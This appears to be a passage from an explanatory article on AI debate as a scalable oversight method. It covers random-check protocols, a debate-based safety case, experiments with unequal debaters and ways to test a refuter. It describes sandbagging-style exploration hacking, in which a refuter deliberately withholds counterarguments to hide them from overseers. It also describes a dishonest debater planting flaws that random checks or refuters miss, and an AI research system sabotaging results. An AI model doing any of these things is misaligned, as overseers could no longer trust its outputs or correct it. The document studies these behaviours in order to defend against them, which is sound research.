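A competent Bob may also be hard to find. The proof shows that he exists, but constructs him with an algorithm that nobody can run because it needs the true answers. His computing needs grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per claim. That is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each claim should have only a few. The theorem originally used a flawed definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

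### Could coin flips replace the refuter?

In an interactive proof, a refuter who only flips coins can settle every problem in PSPACE. This suggests that AI debate might not need a skilled refuter.

There is a good case for trying to replace the defender's opponent with a coin. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. A coin needs no training, can't be persuaded, can't collude with the defender, and doesn't fall behind as the defender improves.

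The usual objection is that the theorem can fail when a computation consults a black box, such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues get around this for computations that tolerate some errors. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the result. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover does the whole computation, lists every question for the human judges with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list.
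2. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks those answers with real human judges.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the verifier's 2/ε checks miss them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is correct anyway. With ε at 1%, 200 checks are enough whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. Tripling the number of checks lowers the 14% bound to 0.25%. The guarantee holds against any cheating prover with polynomial computing power if the cryptography is sound.

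In a second protocol, the verifier asks the black box only one question, but the black box has to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but a human judge can't, because most points don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

The opposing case is that arguments in ordinary language are rarely robust. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation with a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues also borrow an example from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system that writes legal contracts, which both papers use to show why oversight has to work with few human judgements. But a contract may not be robust, since, as the 2023 paper notes,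 misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions. A dishonest defender could choose that kind of flaw, and random checks would almost never find it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this does little for an argument in which every step is essential. If there are 10,000 steps and five people are asked about each, a dishonest prover still needs to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers to change one step. The computation tolerates two wrong answers, so ε is 0.004%, and 2/ε is 50,000 checks, as many as there are answers. Redundancy would help if it came from several independent arguments for the same conclusion.

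The choice between the two views therefore depends mainly on the smallest share of wrong steps that can support a false conclusion. Random checks take little work if that share is 1%, but are useless if it is one in a million. It also matters whether people can judge a step on its own, and whether the defender has to commit to every answer before learning which ones the judge will check. An ordinary debate in prose doesn't meet the last condition, because the defender writes each statement after seeing the challenge.

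For most debates in ordinary language, a random refuter therefore gives very little assurance. It is more promising for questions that depend on a large body of evidence, such as whether most studies support a drug. Mathematical claims are another exception, since debaters could write their proofs in a formal language such as Lean and have a program check every step. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their method. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only robust computations.

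### What training would have to guarantee

If coins can't do the job, a developer has to show that the trained refuter can. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

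- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
- Near such an equilibrium, the system makes few mistakes.
- The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
- The system is used where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

The first claim rules out a refuter who makes many random errors, because that refuter could do better by making fewer. A plateau in performance isn't enough to establish the claim. The models may have settled on a strategy that is only locally the best, or they may be deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a refuter might never use certain good counterarguments, to hide them from people. Its results could look like those of a refuter who misses flaws by accident.

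The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The same test can detect an erratic refuter, because a large fall would mean Bob had been missing flaws he was able to find. The test can miss the problem if Bob also holds back during the extra training.

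In related advice, the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate recommends that developers update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgements to average out over training, but a refuter's random errors don't do so in the same way, because a missed flaw always benefits the lying side.

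They also propose to debate each finished research paper n times and use it only if it passes every time. Suppose the refuter catches a false paper 30% of the time, independently in each debate. Then 2.8% of false papers pass ten debates. But if a true paper passes each debate with probability 95%, only 60% of true papers pass all ten. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the refuter misses the same flaw every time.

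### Experiments with unequal debaters

In the first experiment on AI debate, published by Irving and colleagues in 2018, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to convince a weak image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment shows that capable debaters can help a weak judge, but it tested only a task in which they could not falsify the pixels they revealed.

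Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two debaters argue for different answers over several rounds, then swap positions in a second run. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge unopposed. The judges were weaker models than the debaters, and the tasks included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. So having a refuter is better than having none, at least when the refuter is as strong as the defender.

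According to Buhl and colleagues, the evidence that debate improves accuracy came mostly from settings where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The improvement had not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no extra information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined how good the refuter has to be, using five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. A poor refuter can therefore do harm as well as fail to help, because the judge may rely on the refuter and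 stop checking.

That study found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also found no advantage from a rebuttal with its standard judge. But with a weakened judge, letting the first debater answer the critique raised accuracy almost to the standard judge's level. The two results are consistent if a rebuttal mainly protects true answers from bad criticism, which a capable judge would recognize anyway.

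Debaters can be unequal even if they are copies of the same model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured what models believed about a set of subjective questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A model may therefore be weak at refuting a claim it believes, which is a reason to test each model on both sides.

Most of these experiments use AI judges in place of people, which may be misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used the same debater throughout, varied only the judge, and measured each judge's accuracy on the topic before the debate began. It found that people corrected their judgements and weaker models didn't. This matters for the safety case, which relies on a model that simulates human judges.

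Human judges do need help, though, and will often not notice if the refuter fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure, falsehoods were as persuasive as the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but only 21% of first answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when a language model argued than when a person did.

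### Testing a protocol before relying on it

An evaluator should first work out which participant may err, since each needs a different test. The evaluator can test the defender by running debates on true claims and counting how many of the claims lose, and test the refuter by running debates on false claims and counting how many of them win. Testing the judge involves measuring its accuracy without any debate and recording how often it checks a critic's claims.

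The arguments for false claims should contain known flaws. The evaluator can take sound arguments, change one step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and have the defender argue for the conclusion as persuasively as possible. The flaws should be at different depths, and some arguments should have none, so that the refuter can't assume there is a flaw to find. A model trained to hide flaws should write some of the arguments, because a dishonest debater won't place flaws at random.

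At each level, the evaluator then measures how often the refuter picks the branch with the flaw when it has been on the right path so far. This takes far fewer debates than measuring the overall success rate. With ten branches at each of six levels, a random refuter finds the flaw once in a million debates, but 200 debates that start at a given level can show that it picks the right branch there only about 10% of the time. A refuter that picks correctly 70% of the time at all six levels finds about 12% of flaws.

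The evaluator should also run complete debates, because multiplying the success rates for each level assumes that errors at different levels are independent. The refuter with a hidden mode, who is skilled in half of all debates and random in the rest, picks the right branch 55% of the time when tested one level at a time. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 2.8% for complete debates, but the true rate is 50%, and a difference like this shows that the errors cluster.

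Next comes the comparison with a random refuter, who should choose from the same list of moves. If the tested refuter picks the right one of q branches with probability h, and errs by trembling, then it moves at random with probability

ε = (1 − h)/(1 − 1/q).

For example, if 82% of choices among ten branches are correct, ε is 0.2. Even if the refuter finds the flaw in all 300 test debates, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

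The pattern of failures suggests a remedy:

| What the tests show | What to try | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The refuter finds a fair share of flaws and misses different ones each time | Repeat the debate and reject the claim if any run reveals a flaw that the judge confirms | Later runs miss the same flaws as the first |
| False conclusions need many wrong steps, and the judge can check steps one at a time | Have the judge pick steps at random after the defender has committed to all of them | Arguments with a single planted flaw pass, or unchecked steps contain more errors than checked ones |
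| The refuter misses flaws that a better model finds | Use a stronger refuter, or train this one further while the defender stays fixed | False claims win as often as before, or the judge stops checking the refuter's claims |

The number of debates needed to find a given flaw depends on how likely the refuter is to find it in a single debate. If that chance is 12%, about 24 debates give a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If it is one in a million, about three million debates are needed. Judge-chosen checks require about 2/ε human judgements, so the evaluator needs an estimate of ε. The evaluator can estimate it by planting more and more flaws in an argument until a false conclusion appears to follow.

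None of these remedies works against obfuscated arguments. In the tests, the refuter would reliably find ordinary flaws but do no better than chance on deliberately hidden ones, even though it correctly says the claim is false. More training would not change this. The evaluator can then switch to prover-estimator debate, or require the defender to give an argument that doesn't depend on every step being correct. The defender won't be able to find such an argument for some true claims, so those would lose along with the false ones. The evaluator can estimate how many true claims would lose by running debates under the same rules on claims already known to be true.
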